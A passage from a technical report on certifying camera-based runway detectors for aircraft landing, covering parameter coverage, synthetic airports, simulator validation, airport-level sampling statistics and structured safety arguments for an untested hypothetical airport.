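A cell counts as filled as soon as it has one data point, even if the model gets it wrong. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They refer to Voas's older account of software faults, in which a test finds a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the error reaches the output. Filling a cell corresponds only to the first condition. One picture of a concrete runway with worn paint, taken from 280 metres in perfect light, would fill the cell for that combination without testing whether the model can find the runway from 6 kilometres away.

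The applicant can make the criterion stricter by requiring several airports in each cell, pictures from every part of the approach and a minimum level of performance. A few pictures of one airport would then no longer be enough to cover a cell. However, the cells still describe only the named parameters, so two airports can be in the same cell even if only one has a canal. The model may also group images differently from the classes, and Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of the model's internal representation as a separate task.

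Different measures of coverage can also give very different results for the same data. One measure uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the data points. Four runways at the extremes of width and slope would enclose the whole rectangle between them, so coverage of those two parameters would count as full even with no runways in the middle. Christensen and colleagues add that a hull can include regions outside the true domain. Another measure uses a sphere around each data point. Stefani and colleagues note that its result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100 per cent. An advantage of counting cells is that a reviewer can ask to see the airports in any one of them.

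Some evidence suggests that covering more combinations improves a model. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that an earlier study found better performance with a dataset that covered more combinations. This is modest support for doing the same in a runway project, because such a dataset may also be more varied in ways nobody measured.

Coverage is more useful for comparing two sets of airports. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* defines the set difference coverage of a target set T and a source set S as |Tₜ \ Sₜ|/|Tₜ|, the share of combinations in T that are missing from S. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) studies how well such measures anticipate a classifier's errors. If T is the set of held-out airports and S the set of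 training airports, a value of 0 for pairs means that every pair of properties in the test also occurs in training. A good score would then be evidence about unfamiliar airports with familiar pairs of properties, but not about unfamiliar pairs.

The same calculation works for a single airport. Suppose the applicant has trained the model to ignore canals and removed the rule that kept Dunmarrow out of the domain. Runway 24 there has a dark surface, worn Annex 14 markings, no approach lights, moorland around it, a slope of 3.5 degrees and a width of 30 metres. The training data contain 14 of its 15 pairs of parameter values. The pair of moorland and narrow width is missing because none of the moorland runways in the data is narrower than 35 metres. The difference is therefore 1/15, or about 7 per cent. At least four of the runway's 20 three-way combinations are also missing, because the missing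 pair forms one with each of the other four parameters. The model may still work at Dunmarrow, but the team now knows to look for another narrow runway on a moor before relying on the model there.

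## Using synthetic airports to fill the parameter space

A synthetic airport is a simulated airport that has no real counterpart and whose parameter values are chosen by the team. A team that cannot find another narrow runway on a moor, for example, can build one in a simulator. Most "synthetic" images in runway research show real airports. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same 260 real airports with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Re-rendering a real airport can supply dusk, clouds or an unusual camera angle, but it does not change parameters such as the 45-metre width of Toulouse's runway. A team therefore needs a synthetic airport to fill a cell of the parameter space that contains no real one.

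Nobody seems to have published a generator of invented airports for runway perception. The closest examples concern drones. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) adapts a procedural city generator, a program that builds a city from rules, to produce random cities for training a drone to find safe landing places. *Enhancing Drone Surveillance with NeRF* (Lindén, Burresi and colleagues) describes SynRender, which places drones and other flying objects at random in eight ready-made towns. SynRender checks that no two objects occupy the same space and labels every picture automatically, both of which an airport generator would also need to do.

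### Building an airport by rule

Suppose the team wants airports with the missing pair of moorland and a width of 30 to 34 metres. A generator could build each one in five steps:

1. It draws a value for every parameter, such as a width of 30 metres, a landing length of 1,500 metres and a slope of 3.4 degrees. If the values break a constraint, it draws again.
2. It lays out the runway and markings by rule. Under Annex 14, a width of 30 metres normally means eight threshold stripes, and this landing length puts the aiming-point markings at least 300 metres past the threshold. A heading of 110 degrees gives the runway number 11.
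3. It adds the pavement texture, the lights and the surroundings, and checks for impossible overlaps, such as a shed on the runway.
4. It places the camera at random positions inside the approach cone and renders a picture from each.
5. It calculates where the runway's corners appear in each picture and saves them as labels.

Redrawing in the first step changes the mix of airports. Suppose the program draws widths evenly from 30 to 60 metres and slopes evenly from 2.3 to 4.7 degrees, and redraws whenever a runway narrower than 45 metres gets a slope above 3.5 degrees. It rejects a quarter of its draws, all of them for narrow runways, so narrow runways fall from half of the airports to a third. The team can avoid this by choosing the cell first and drawing values only within it.

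Synthetic airports are easier to label than real ones because the program that generates them already has the coordinates of the runway corners. If the camera points along the centreline, the formula for a runway's apparent width also gives the position of its corners in the picture. With LARD 2.0's camera, each near corner of a runway 30 metres wide is 2.2 pixels from the middle of the picture at 6 kilometres and 47.5 pixels at 280 metres. For real airports, Bougacha and colleagues had to correct the corner coordinates separately for each image source, because the same coordinates did not always fall on the same spot. They labelled threshold stripes by hand in 500 overhead pictures and trained a detector to find the others.

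A file format from X-Plane (2021) could supply many of the options. It allows fictional airports and offers 20 kinds of asphalt, 9 kinds of concrete, 7 marking styles, and 12 approach-light systems or none. That makes 29 × 7 × 13 = 2,639 combinations before varying width or slope. The marking codes set the pattern of the paint but not its wear, so a team could not use them to request worn paint on pale concrete. The format also excludes buildings and terrain textures. A program that wrote only this file would put its runway on whatever landscape X-Plane has at those coordinates, so a team that wanted a runway on a moor would have to choose coordinates on one.

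### What earlier simulations varied

Scenic is a programming language for describing random scenes. The user states how each property may vary and which constraints apply, and the software generates scenes that satisfy them. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) combined Scenic with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures, to test TaxiNet. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway's centreline.

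The researchers used one real runway in X-Plane and varied the aircraft's starting distance along the runway, its sideways offset, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9 per cent it left the runway.

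Plotting the results against each parameter revealed several causes of poor performance. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning and at about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, so they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, and the erratic behaviour disappeared.

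Retraining the network on new random scenes raised the success rate to 82 per cent. A version trained with extra scenes around the crossing reached 86 per cent but did worse on the rest of the runway. In another test, training the 82 per cent network further with 20 per cent more images raised the rate to 85 per cent when the extra images were of general scenes, but lowered it to 73 per cent when they all showed the crossing. A team that fills one cell with thousands of similar synthetic airports could damage performance in other cells in the same way, so it should retest them after retraining.

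Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues used Scenic and X-Plane to study runway detection in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021). They trained detectors on 8,000 images of approaches to Lisbon, then changed one condition at a time. Changing the time of day, the clouds or the aircraft's attitude had fairly small effects on the score. The score dropped sharply at Paris-Orly, and at Hamad International Airport in Qatar it was a fraction of the Lisbon score.

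This is good evidence that a detector trained at one airport may fail at another, although few developers would train on only one. It does not show which property of the new airports caused the drop in performance, because Lisbon and Hamad differ in pavement, layout and surroundings. A simulator that only re-renders real airports cannot separate their effects.

### What invented airports make possible

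With a generator, the team can change one property and keep the rest fixed. It could put a Lisbon-like runway in a Hamad-like desert, and a Hamad-like runway in Lisbon's surroundings. If the detector fails in the desert with both runways, the surroundings are probably responsible.

The same method could replace the guessed limits in the membership test's rule on surroundings. The team could build a synthetic copy of Dunmarrow and move the canal through ten distances and seven angles. Rendering each arrangement from 30 camera positions would produce 2,100 pictures. If the failures stop once the canal is 180 metres away, the rule's 300-metre limit may exclude airports unnecessarily. The team could also test this by editing photographs, but a generator keeps the canal in the right place throughout the approach.

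Synthetic airports can fill the empty cells, given enough computing time. The linked limit on slope and width leaves 3,600 cells in the domain. Three synthetic airports per cell, with 30 pictures per airport, would require 324,000 pictures. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on standard hardware to generate up to about 30,000 pictures from one source. At that rate, the whole set would take about 7 to 18 days.

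A generator can also separate features that nearly always occur together at large airports, such as a runway and a parallel taxiway. The team can generate wide runways without taxiways, and taxiway-like strips with no runway beside them. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme approach called domain randomisation, in which developers vary textures and lighting so widely that a real picture looks to the model like one more variation. Such pictures can be useful for training even if they are unrealistic, but they are much less useful for testing, because a failure on purple asphalt is little evidence of how the model would perform in a real landing.

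The number of possible synthetic layouts is unlimited, but they are less independent than they look. Ten thousand airports that use the same 29 pavement textures and the same few tree models also share any faults in them.

### One simulator or several

Bougacha and colleagues showed how much the choice of simulator matters by training eleven detectors on different combinations of five image sources. Five detectors learned from one source each, five from all but one, and one from all five.

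The detector trained only on X-Plane did poorly on images from the other sources and had the lowest average. The detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's images, probably because both sources drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain. Google Earth was the best single source, perhaps because it combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average, and leaving out any one source lowered it. That detector presumably also had the most training images, which may explain part of its lead.

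A good result on synthetic airports from one simulator is evidence only about that simulator's images, because the detector may have learned, for example, how X-Plane draws asphalt. EASA lists collecting data from a single source among the causes of error that an applicant should look for. An applicant can address this by rendering each synthetic airport in several simulators and comparing the failure rates. If the detector has trouble with narrow runways in only one simulator, the rendering is a likely cause.

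Rendering images is harder for invented airports than for real ones. Three of LARD 2.0's five image sources are virtual globes, which show photographs of the actual Earth and so cannot easily display an airport that does not exist. The other two are Flight Simulator and X-Plane, and X-Plane is the weakest source for training. A team could also use general graphics software such as Unreal Engine, which is widely used for video games. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an approach simulator with configurable airports built in Unreal Engine.

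None of the eleven detectors was tested on real photographs in this comparison. Chigot and colleagues did run such a test, using 200 daytime and 200 night-time photographs from eight airports that were not in any training set. Their real training data were 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 airports. Their synthetic data were 10,000 X-Plane images of 199 real airports, half by day and half by night. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

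| Training data | Real daytime photographs | Real night-time photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

In daylight, the detector trained only on X-Plane images nearly matched the one trained on photographs, and at night it was far better. However, it was trained on ten times as many images and airports, and both detectors had already learned general features from photographs of everyday objects. Combining the two kinds of data gave the best daytime score. The night-time result is the closest to filling an empty cell in the parameter space, because the training data included no real photographs taken at night. Even with the improvement from synthetic images, the night-time score was still well below the daytime one.

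### What a generator leaves out

A generator varies only what its developers thought of. If nobody on the team thought of canals, none of the 10,000 airports it generates will have one, and a detector that confuses canals with runways can pass every test. Generating another 10,000 airports would not help. The same people probably wrote both the parameter list and the generator, so both omit canals, and passing more tests may even make the team more confident in the incomplete list.

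The TaxiNet study shows how real airports can reveal problems that the chosen parameters don't cover. Fremont and colleagues did not include runway crossings among their six parameters. They found the problem with crossings because the real runway happened to have one and the aircraft's starting point varied along the runway. An invented runway would have had a crossing only if somebody had programmed it. Re-rendered airports keep some of this advantage, since a satellite photograph of Dunmarrow shows the canal whether or not anyone has considered it important.

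The aircraft's shadow is a partial exception. It was not one of the six parameters either, but X-Plane produced it from the sun's position and the aircraft's shape. A simulator with realistic physics can therefore reveal unexpected effects of things it already contains. It might show, for example, that low sun on wet asphalt hides the threshold stripes, but it cannot add a canal that is missing from its scenery.

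The generator also has its own distribution of airports. If it chooses evenly among six kinds of surroundings, a sixth of its airports are in deserts, whatever the real share. A failure rate of 1 per cent over all these airports depends on the generator's settings. The team could match the settings to a world database of widths and slopes, but no database records how often an unlisted feature occurs. Synthetic airports therefore cannot replace a sample of real ones for estimating how often the model will fail at unseen airports.

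### EASA's preference for real test data

EASA allows applicants to add synthetic data where a dataset is incomplete or unrepresentative, but says the test set should "ideally" come from real data, "complemented by synthetic data where appropriate". It gives the example of data at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Surrogate models, which approximate a slower but more accurate computer model, may be tested entirely on that model's output. A runway detector works on camera images, so this exception does not apply to it.

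An applicant can use synthetic airports fairly freely in training, but needs a reason for each use in the test set. Using one is reasonable when a cell of the parameter space contains no real airport, since no real test is possible. The justification is much weaker when the cell contains real airports that the team found too expensive to visit.

### Checking the generator against real runways

Before relying on synthetic tests, the team should check whether the model behaves the same way on synthetic and real pictures. It can photograph approaches to a set of real runways and record the aircraft's position and attitude, the time and the weather for each picture. It can then build the same runways in the simulator, render them from the same positions with the same light and camera settings, and run the model on both pictures in each matched pair.

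Ducoffe and colleagues included a related task in the first LARD dataset, in which a detector learns from synthetic images of certain runways and is tested on real footage of the same runways. The footage came from online landing videos that did not record the aircraft's position, so matching a synthetic image exactly to a real one would require working out the position from the real image. Aircraft that log their GPS position, like those that took the photographs for Chigot and colleagues, are a better source.

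The invented results below are for 400 matched pairs.

| | Model finds the runway in the synthetic picture | Model misses it in the synthetic picture |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the runway in the photograph | 372 | 4 |
| Model misses it in the photograph | 16 | 8 |

The model misses 24 of the real runways (6 per cent) but only 12 of the synthetic ones (3 per cent), so the simulator makes the task look too easy. Only 8 of the 24 real failures also occur in simulation. Even if the totals had been equal, the model could have failed on different pictures, making the synthetic tests a poor guide to which runways are difficult. The team should therefore compare results for each runway and each part of the approach as well as the totals.

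Building each real runway twice in the simulator is worthwhile because it helps separate rendering problems from missing parameters. One version is a detailed replica that includes everything visible around the airport, and the other uses only the values in the parameter table, as the generator would for an invented airport. Suppose the model misses the runway in 7 per cent of real photographs of Dunmarrow and 7 per cent of pictures of the replica, but in only 1 per cent of pictures of the simplified version. The simulator's rendering is then probably adequate, and the parameters have left out something important, such as a canal. Finding such an omission requires comparing the generator's output with a real place.

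Other measures compare the images without running the runway model. Zhu and colleagues propose one that uses features from a general-purpose vision network. For each stage of the approach, it measures whether, for example, a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than mountain, desert or urban ones. It needs no matched pairs, and it could reveal when a synthetic moor looks like a desert. They do not offer it as a safety threshold, and they warn that a small overall difference between real and synthetic images does not prove that the synthetic ones cover the real variation. They consider performance on the task more direct evidence of usefulness.

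If the generator fails the comparison, better source material may help. SynRender's developers found that 3D models from general collections left an unacceptably large gap between simulated and real drones, and got better results with models made from images of real drones. Pavement and paint textures from photographs of real runways might bring a similar improvement. The team should then repeat the comparison on runways it did not use to adjust the generator.

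Matched pairs can validate the generator only where real runways exist, but the applicant most needs the generator for cells that have none. If synthetic and real results agree for narrow runways on farmland and wide runways on moors, the applicant can reasonably expect them to agree for narrow runways on moors too. This inference is weaker if the empty cell is at the edge of the domain and its neighbours are also empty, so the applicant should usually exclude such a cell.

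## Counting airports instead of images

Suppose a team photographs 5,000 approaches to Dunmarrow 24 and the model finds the runway every time. This is strong evidence about Dunmarrow, but 50 approaches would be almost as useful for predicting what happens at the next airport, because every picture shows the same canal, peat and paint. A parametric domain covers every airport that fits its parameters, and all 5,000 approaches test the model at only one of them.

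A large image dataset can cover very few airports. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a safety study for the FAA, develops a safety argument for a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system's network was trained on 179,327 simulated images and tested on another 26,396, all showing the same runway at Grant County International Airport.

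A version of the network trained only on afternoon images had a test error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night, so the data were varied enough to show that error depended on light, but not whether it depended on the airport. Paul and colleagues describe the version trained on all conditions as generalising across light and weather, which is the widest claim the data support.

The membership test applies to one approach to one runway, but evidence is better counted by airport, because a second runway at the same airport partly repeats the evidence from the first. An applicant can count an airport as failing if any of its qualifying approaches fails.

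### Leakage between datasets

Treating images as independent also causes errors when a team divides its data. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues warned that a random split would put images of the same runway in both the training and validation sets, and that these images are so similar that information would leak from one set to the other. They instead split their data by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 others for validation.

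That keeps each runway in one set, but may put runways from the same airport in different sets. The images came from the original LARD training set, which covers only 16 airports, so some of the 27 runways must share an airport. Bougacha and colleagues split LARD 2.0 by airport to prevent what they call "location-specific leakage".

The earlier figures on memorised runways come from the report on Daedalean's landing system, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). They suggest how misleading a random split can be. The team measured the small error on "real training images" using pictures held back at random, some of them taken a fraction of a second before or after a picture used in training. A developer with only those pictures would have expected a median threshold error about a tenth as large as the one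 on runways excluded from training.

### What extra images are worth

Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information a sample loses when its members come in groups. With m images from each airport and a correlation r between results at the same airport, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would estimate the average failure rate equally well. The correlation r is the share of the variation in results that lies between airports. It is 0 if the airport makes no difference, and 1 if the model always succeeds at some airports and always fails at the others.

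The half of LARD 2.0 reserved for testing contains roughly 55,000 images from 130 airports, or about 423 per airport. The values of r in the table are illustrative.

| r | Design effect | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55,000 |
| 0.1 | 43 | about 1,270 |
| 0.3 | 128 | about 430 |
| 1 | 423 | 130 |

Taking more pictures at the same airports barely helps. If r is 0.1, doubling the images per airport raises the effective number from about 1,273 to 1,286. With k airports, the effective number can never exceed k/r, which is 1,300 here. Doubling the number of airports instead would double it. The formula assumes the same number of images at every airport, and an unequal split usually lowers the effective number further.

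Some airports can have high failure rates even when r is small. In the earlier mixed-model example with s equal to 1, some airports fail about seven times as often as a typical one, yet r is only about 0.023. The 55,000 images would then be equivalent to about 5,100 independent images, which is plenty for estimating the average failure rate but does not reduce the rate at the bad airports.

Frames from a single approach are even more alike. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how far apart in time two of the network's errors must be to be uncorrelated, and found an average of about 3 seconds over the training approaches. At six frames a second, 18 successive frames contain about as much information as one independent frame. A 90-second approach produces 540 frames, but they contain only about as much information as 30 independent ones. A developer can allow for this by keeping only 30 frames,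 but they all still show the same runway.

### The flights to Vero Beach

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its prototype to the FAA on two flights along Florida's Atlantic coast. A camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 sent images to an onboard computer, and a tablet in the cabin displayed the guidance. The team later compared the guidance with GPS positions, which it assumed were accurate to 10 metres. Over the two flights, the pilot flew 18 approaches to four runways at two airports. Each flight ended with a landing at a third airport, Melbourne.

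| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in sharp turns |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began 1.4 nautical miles out at first, and closer in as the light faded |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two approaches, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance on all three, despite sun glare |

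The losses in sharp turns were due mainly to the computer, which could search for the runway at most once every 1.4 seconds, rather than to the airport. The range at Sebastian 23 was shorter because of darkness, and the FAA's pilots remarked that in the evening they could see a runway the system did not detect.

The problems at Vero Beach concerned the airport itself. On two approaches to 12L, a parallel runway came into view first and the system detected several runways at once. It assigned its estimates a high uncertainty and gave no guidance. On the first approach to 12R, the system slightly underestimated the aircraft's distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width.

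On a flight between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with a threshold and a far end. This is the closest real case to the invented canal at Dunmarrow. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in these flights mostly to a lack of data and to settings that favoured finding every runway. The system accepts a runway only after several consecutive detections, but a river that stays in view can also pass this test.

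Five of the seven approaches to unfamiliar runways produced guidance. All seven were at Vero Beach, so they sample only one unseen airport. The flights showed that the system could work at an airport absent from its training data and revealed faults that the team could fix, but they can't show how many other airports would give the same result. The system also flew without its monitor for unusual images, which was still unfinished.

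### When every tested airport passes

Whether Vero Beach passed depends on what counts as failing. If an airport fails when the system gives no guidance on half of the approaches to one of its runways, Vero Beach failed. If only misleading guidance counts, it may have passed, provided the errors on 12R were within the limit. An applicant needs to settle the definition before flying, or they may be tempted to choose one that suits the results.

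One workable way to define a failing airport is by a fixed test. For example, the team could fly 20 approaches to each airport, spread over its qualifying runways and the permitted lighting conditions, and fail the airport if any approach produces misleading guidance or more than one produces no guidance. An airport with a hidden problem can still pass by chance. If 5 per cent of approaches to an airport produce misleading guidance, the chance that none of the 20 does is 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). The bounds below limit the share of airports that would fail the test, which is smaller than the share with some hidden problem.

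Suppose the team draws n airports at random from a very large number, and all of them pass. If a share p of all airports would fail, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the largest share that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Airports tested, all passing | Share that may still fail |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
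| 299 | 1.0% |

If none of n airports produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. One failure among 40 airports raises the limit to 11.3 per cent, and a claim of 1 per cent with one failure requires 473 airports instead of 299. Putting 55,000 images into the formula gives about 0.005 per cent, but that would be a share of images, and it would be valid only if the images were independent.

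A real domain contains a finite number of airports, so testing a large part of it leaves fewer places for a failure to hide. Suppose 1,000 airports pass the membership test, and the team tests 500 of them at random. If four of the 1,000 would fail, the chance of missing all four is

(500/1000) × (499/999) × (498/998) × (497/997) = 6.2%

The chance is 3.1 per cent for five failing airports, so the applicant can rule out five at 95 per cent confidence, but not four.

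| Airports tested out of 1,000, all passing | Failing airports that may remain |
|---|---|
| 40 | 70 |
| 130 | 21 |
| 299 | 8 |
| 500 | 4 |
| 900 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the applicant has tested every airport, so the claim has become a list of approved airports. Defining the domain by parameters then adds only airports that qualify later, such as a new airport or one that has repainted its runway. The calculation does not cover those airports, because they were not among the 1,000 when the team drew its sample.

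### How the applicant chooses the airports

These figures assume a random draw, and so does the generalisation bound that EASA requests under objective LM-04. Balduzzi and colleagues set out the assumption explicitly. The training, validation and test data must be independent samples from the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in service. If they are, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a test set of n images limits the gap between test and service to the following ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

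ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities for the normal distribution. This bound depends on test results. As an example of how loose the complexity-based alternatives can be, Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5 per cent for an image classifier whose measured accuracy is 65 per cent.

In their worked example, they assumed a million test images and a σ of at most 5, and required a probability of error below one in ten million across all the quantities they bound. The gap is then at most 0.029, in units of the network's own estimated uncertainty. They had no such test set, so they assumed one would give the same results as their validation data.

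They estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames a second, or 9 hours at 30, and add that the images from the faster camera would be less diverse. The formula gives 0.029 in both cases, and would do so even if the aircraft spent all 46 hours approaching one runway.

Daedalean's more than 200,000 real images came from 14 airports. With n = 14 and the same σ, the formula gives a gap of 7.7, which is too large to be useful. The appropriate σ for airport averages might be smaller than 5, but a team needs results from many airports to find out.

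Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there had a clear bias, probably from a lack of training data. They disclose the exclusion, and it does no harm in a demonstration. In an application for approval, it would remove the kind of airport that the bound is supposed to account for. If one of 40 tested airports fails and the applicant drops it, the zero-failure formula gives 7.4 per cent for the other 39, but the correct figure, counting all 40, is 11.3 per cent.

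A random sample needs a sampling frame, the full set of airports that could be selected for testing. For a parametric domain, the frame should contain every airport that passes the membership test. LARD 2.0's frame is narrower, because it contains only busy airports with good satellite images. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 eligible airports fit that description, and the team tests 130 of the 300, chosen at random, and all pass. The team can then say with 95 per cent confidence that at most five of the 300 would fail. That limit does not apply to the other 700, which had no chance of selection.

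Both criteria could plausibly be related to performance. Busy airports probably repaint their markings more often. Airports with poor satellite images may be more remote, with different ground around them, although the quality of those images has no effect on a camera in an aircraft. Giving extra weight to the few quieter airports in the sample would not help if none of them resembles Dunmarrow.

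Some of the airports drawn for the sample will refuse permission or be too expensive to reach, and a team that replaces them with convenient ones has changed the sampling frame. If a cautious applicant cannot test an airport in the sample, it counts that airport as a failure or removes that type of airport from the domain.

### Stratified sampling

A random sample of 40 airports can easily miss a small group entirely, such as 20 moorland airports among the 1,000 eligible ones. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the frame into groups called strata, such as moorland and everything else, and drawing at random within each.

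To estimate the share of airports that fail across the whole domain, the team weights each stratum's result by the stratum's share of the frame. If moorland airports make up 2 per cent of the frame but 5 of the 40 airports tested, their result still gets a weight of 2 per cent. Without the weights, a problem found only at moorland airports would look more common than it is.

Stratifying guarantees that the team tests airports in each group, but the sample from a small group may still be too small to be informative. If the team tests 5 of the 20 moorland airports and all 5 pass, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 8 of the 20 would fail. To lower that limit to one, 16 airports would have to be tested and all would have to pass. The team might as well test the other four too and approve all the moorland airports by name, while keeping a parametric claim for larger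 groups.

The strata also depend on the named parameters, so a team that has never considered canals will not create a stratum for them. Random selection within each stratum still gives airports with canals a chance of entering the sample, which is a strong reason not to choose the airports by hand.

### Predicting the result at the next airport

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one, without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. Dario and colleagues list it as a way to monitor a model in operation. Developers usually apply it to individual images, but a team can apply it to airports by giving each airport one score, such as the share of its images in which the model misses the runway.

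Suppose the team has scores for 39 airports and draws one more at random from the same frame. Before anyone looks at the results, each of the 40 is equally likely to have the worst score, so the new airport has a 1 in 40 chance. If the worst of the 39 misses 4 per cent of its runways, the team can predict that the new airport will miss no more than 4 per cent, using a method that is right at least 97.5 per cent of the time. Nineteen airports would be enough for 95 per cent. More images of the same airports would make each score more precise but would not raise either percentage.

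This avoids the mixed model's assumption that differences between airports follow a normal distribution, which a single canal could violate. The guarantee still applies only to an airport drawn at random. An airline that opens a route to Dunmarrow has not chosen it at random, and the calculation ignores what Dunmarrow looks like.

Domain generalisation, the branch of machine learning concerned with performance on new groups of data, also treats the group as the unit. If results vary between airports with standard deviation b and within an airport with standard deviation w, the variance of an average over k airports with m images each is

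b²/k + w²/(km)

More images reduce only the second term. Theoretical bounds in this field typically have the same structure, with one term that shrinks only as the number of groups grows.

A team with few airports can hold out each one in turn. With 14 airports, it trains 14 versions of the model on 13 airports each and tests every version on the airport it has not seen. This gives 14 results for unseen airports instead of two or three. The results are not fully independent, because any two versions share 12 training airports. They also evaluate the training method rather than the model that goes into service. That model is normally a fifteenth one trained on all 14 airports, which leaves no unseen airport to test it on.

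### An average and a guarantee for each airport

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail often at a few airports. Suppose it fails on half of the approaches at 10 of the 1,000 eligible airports and on 0.5 per cent of the approaches at the other 990. The average over airports is 1 per cent. If the ten airports receive only 0.1 per cent of all landings, the average over landings is 0.55 per cent. A random sample of 40 airports has a 66 per cent chance of including none of the ten.

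Neither average is much use to a crew that flies to one of the ten airports every day. The parametric claim is stricter than either average because a single failing runway makes it false.

A zero-failure bound is closer to that claim because it counts failing airports, but it limits only their number. After 500 successful tests, up to four of the remaining 500 airports may fail, and the airline flying to Dunmarrow needs to know whether Dunmarrow is one of them. More tests elsewhere would lower that limit but would not show whether the model fails at Dunmarrow. The applicant can test there, or find evidence that the properties that distinguish Dunmarrow from the tested airports do not affect the model.

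## Building and judging the argument for an unseen airport

To justify using the model at Dunmarrow without testing it there, an applicant has to combine airport records, results from other airports and studies of what the model responds to. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learned components, shows how to arrange this evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates in which the applicant states a claim and repeatedly divides it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. The applicant also records the context in which the claim should hold and the assumptions behind it. The full process has six stages and produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

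The top claim in AMLAS is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The description of that environment is part of the context, so the applicant relies on it without proving it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that the applicant may need a separate argument to justify confidence in the description, and that researchers are still studying how to show that an ODD is complete. An error in the description is a serious risk in a parametric domain, so the applicant should turn the description into claims that need evidence.

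For Dunmarrow, the top claim could be that the model gives misleading guidance on approaches to runway 24 no more often than its safety requirement allows. The five sub-claims below adapt AMLAS to a single airport.

| Sub-claim | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Dunmarrow is inside the domain | A record is wrong, and the runway passes by mistake |
| The parameters capture what affects performance | An unlisted feature, such as the canal, raises the failure rate |
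| The data cover Dunmarrow's combination of values | Each value occurs in the data, but not together with the others |
| The team tested enough independently chosen airports | The team picked convenient airports, or counted images |
| The airport's records are still true on the day | Workers moved the threshold last week |

The top claim depends on all five sub-claims. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is about 77 per cent (0.95⁵).

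### What counts as enough evidence

To show that Dunmarrow 24 is inside the domain, the applicant should present the result of the membership test, with a dated official record for each value and a recent photograph of the markings. A number copied from a commercial database is not enough. Kaakai and colleagues use "inlier" for data that appear to lie well inside an ODD only because of an error, such as mixed-up units. If somebody reads a width of 45 feet as 45 metres, a runway less than 14 metres wide appears in the middle of the allowed range, where a reviewer looking for borderline cases will not notice it. An assessor should ask what independent evidence confirms each value. For width, this could be the number of threshold stripes.

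The sub-claim about the parameters needs evidence that airports with the same values give the same results. Good evidence includes a low upper limit on the unexplained variation between airports in the mixed model, and a search for missing factors that found factors planted to test it. Neither saliency maps nor expert review of the parameter list is enough by itself. It is useful to ask the applicant which two tested airports have the most similar parameter values and the most different results.

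Coverage has to be checked for Dunmarrow's own values, because a dataset can contain 95 per cent of all the pairs in the domain and still lack the one that matters there. Coarse classes can also produce a high percentage. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided three position parameters into ten intervals each, their data filled about 700 of the 1,000 resulting boxes, but with one interval per parameter the same data would have had full coverage. They judged their data incomplete, partly because they still needed desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres.

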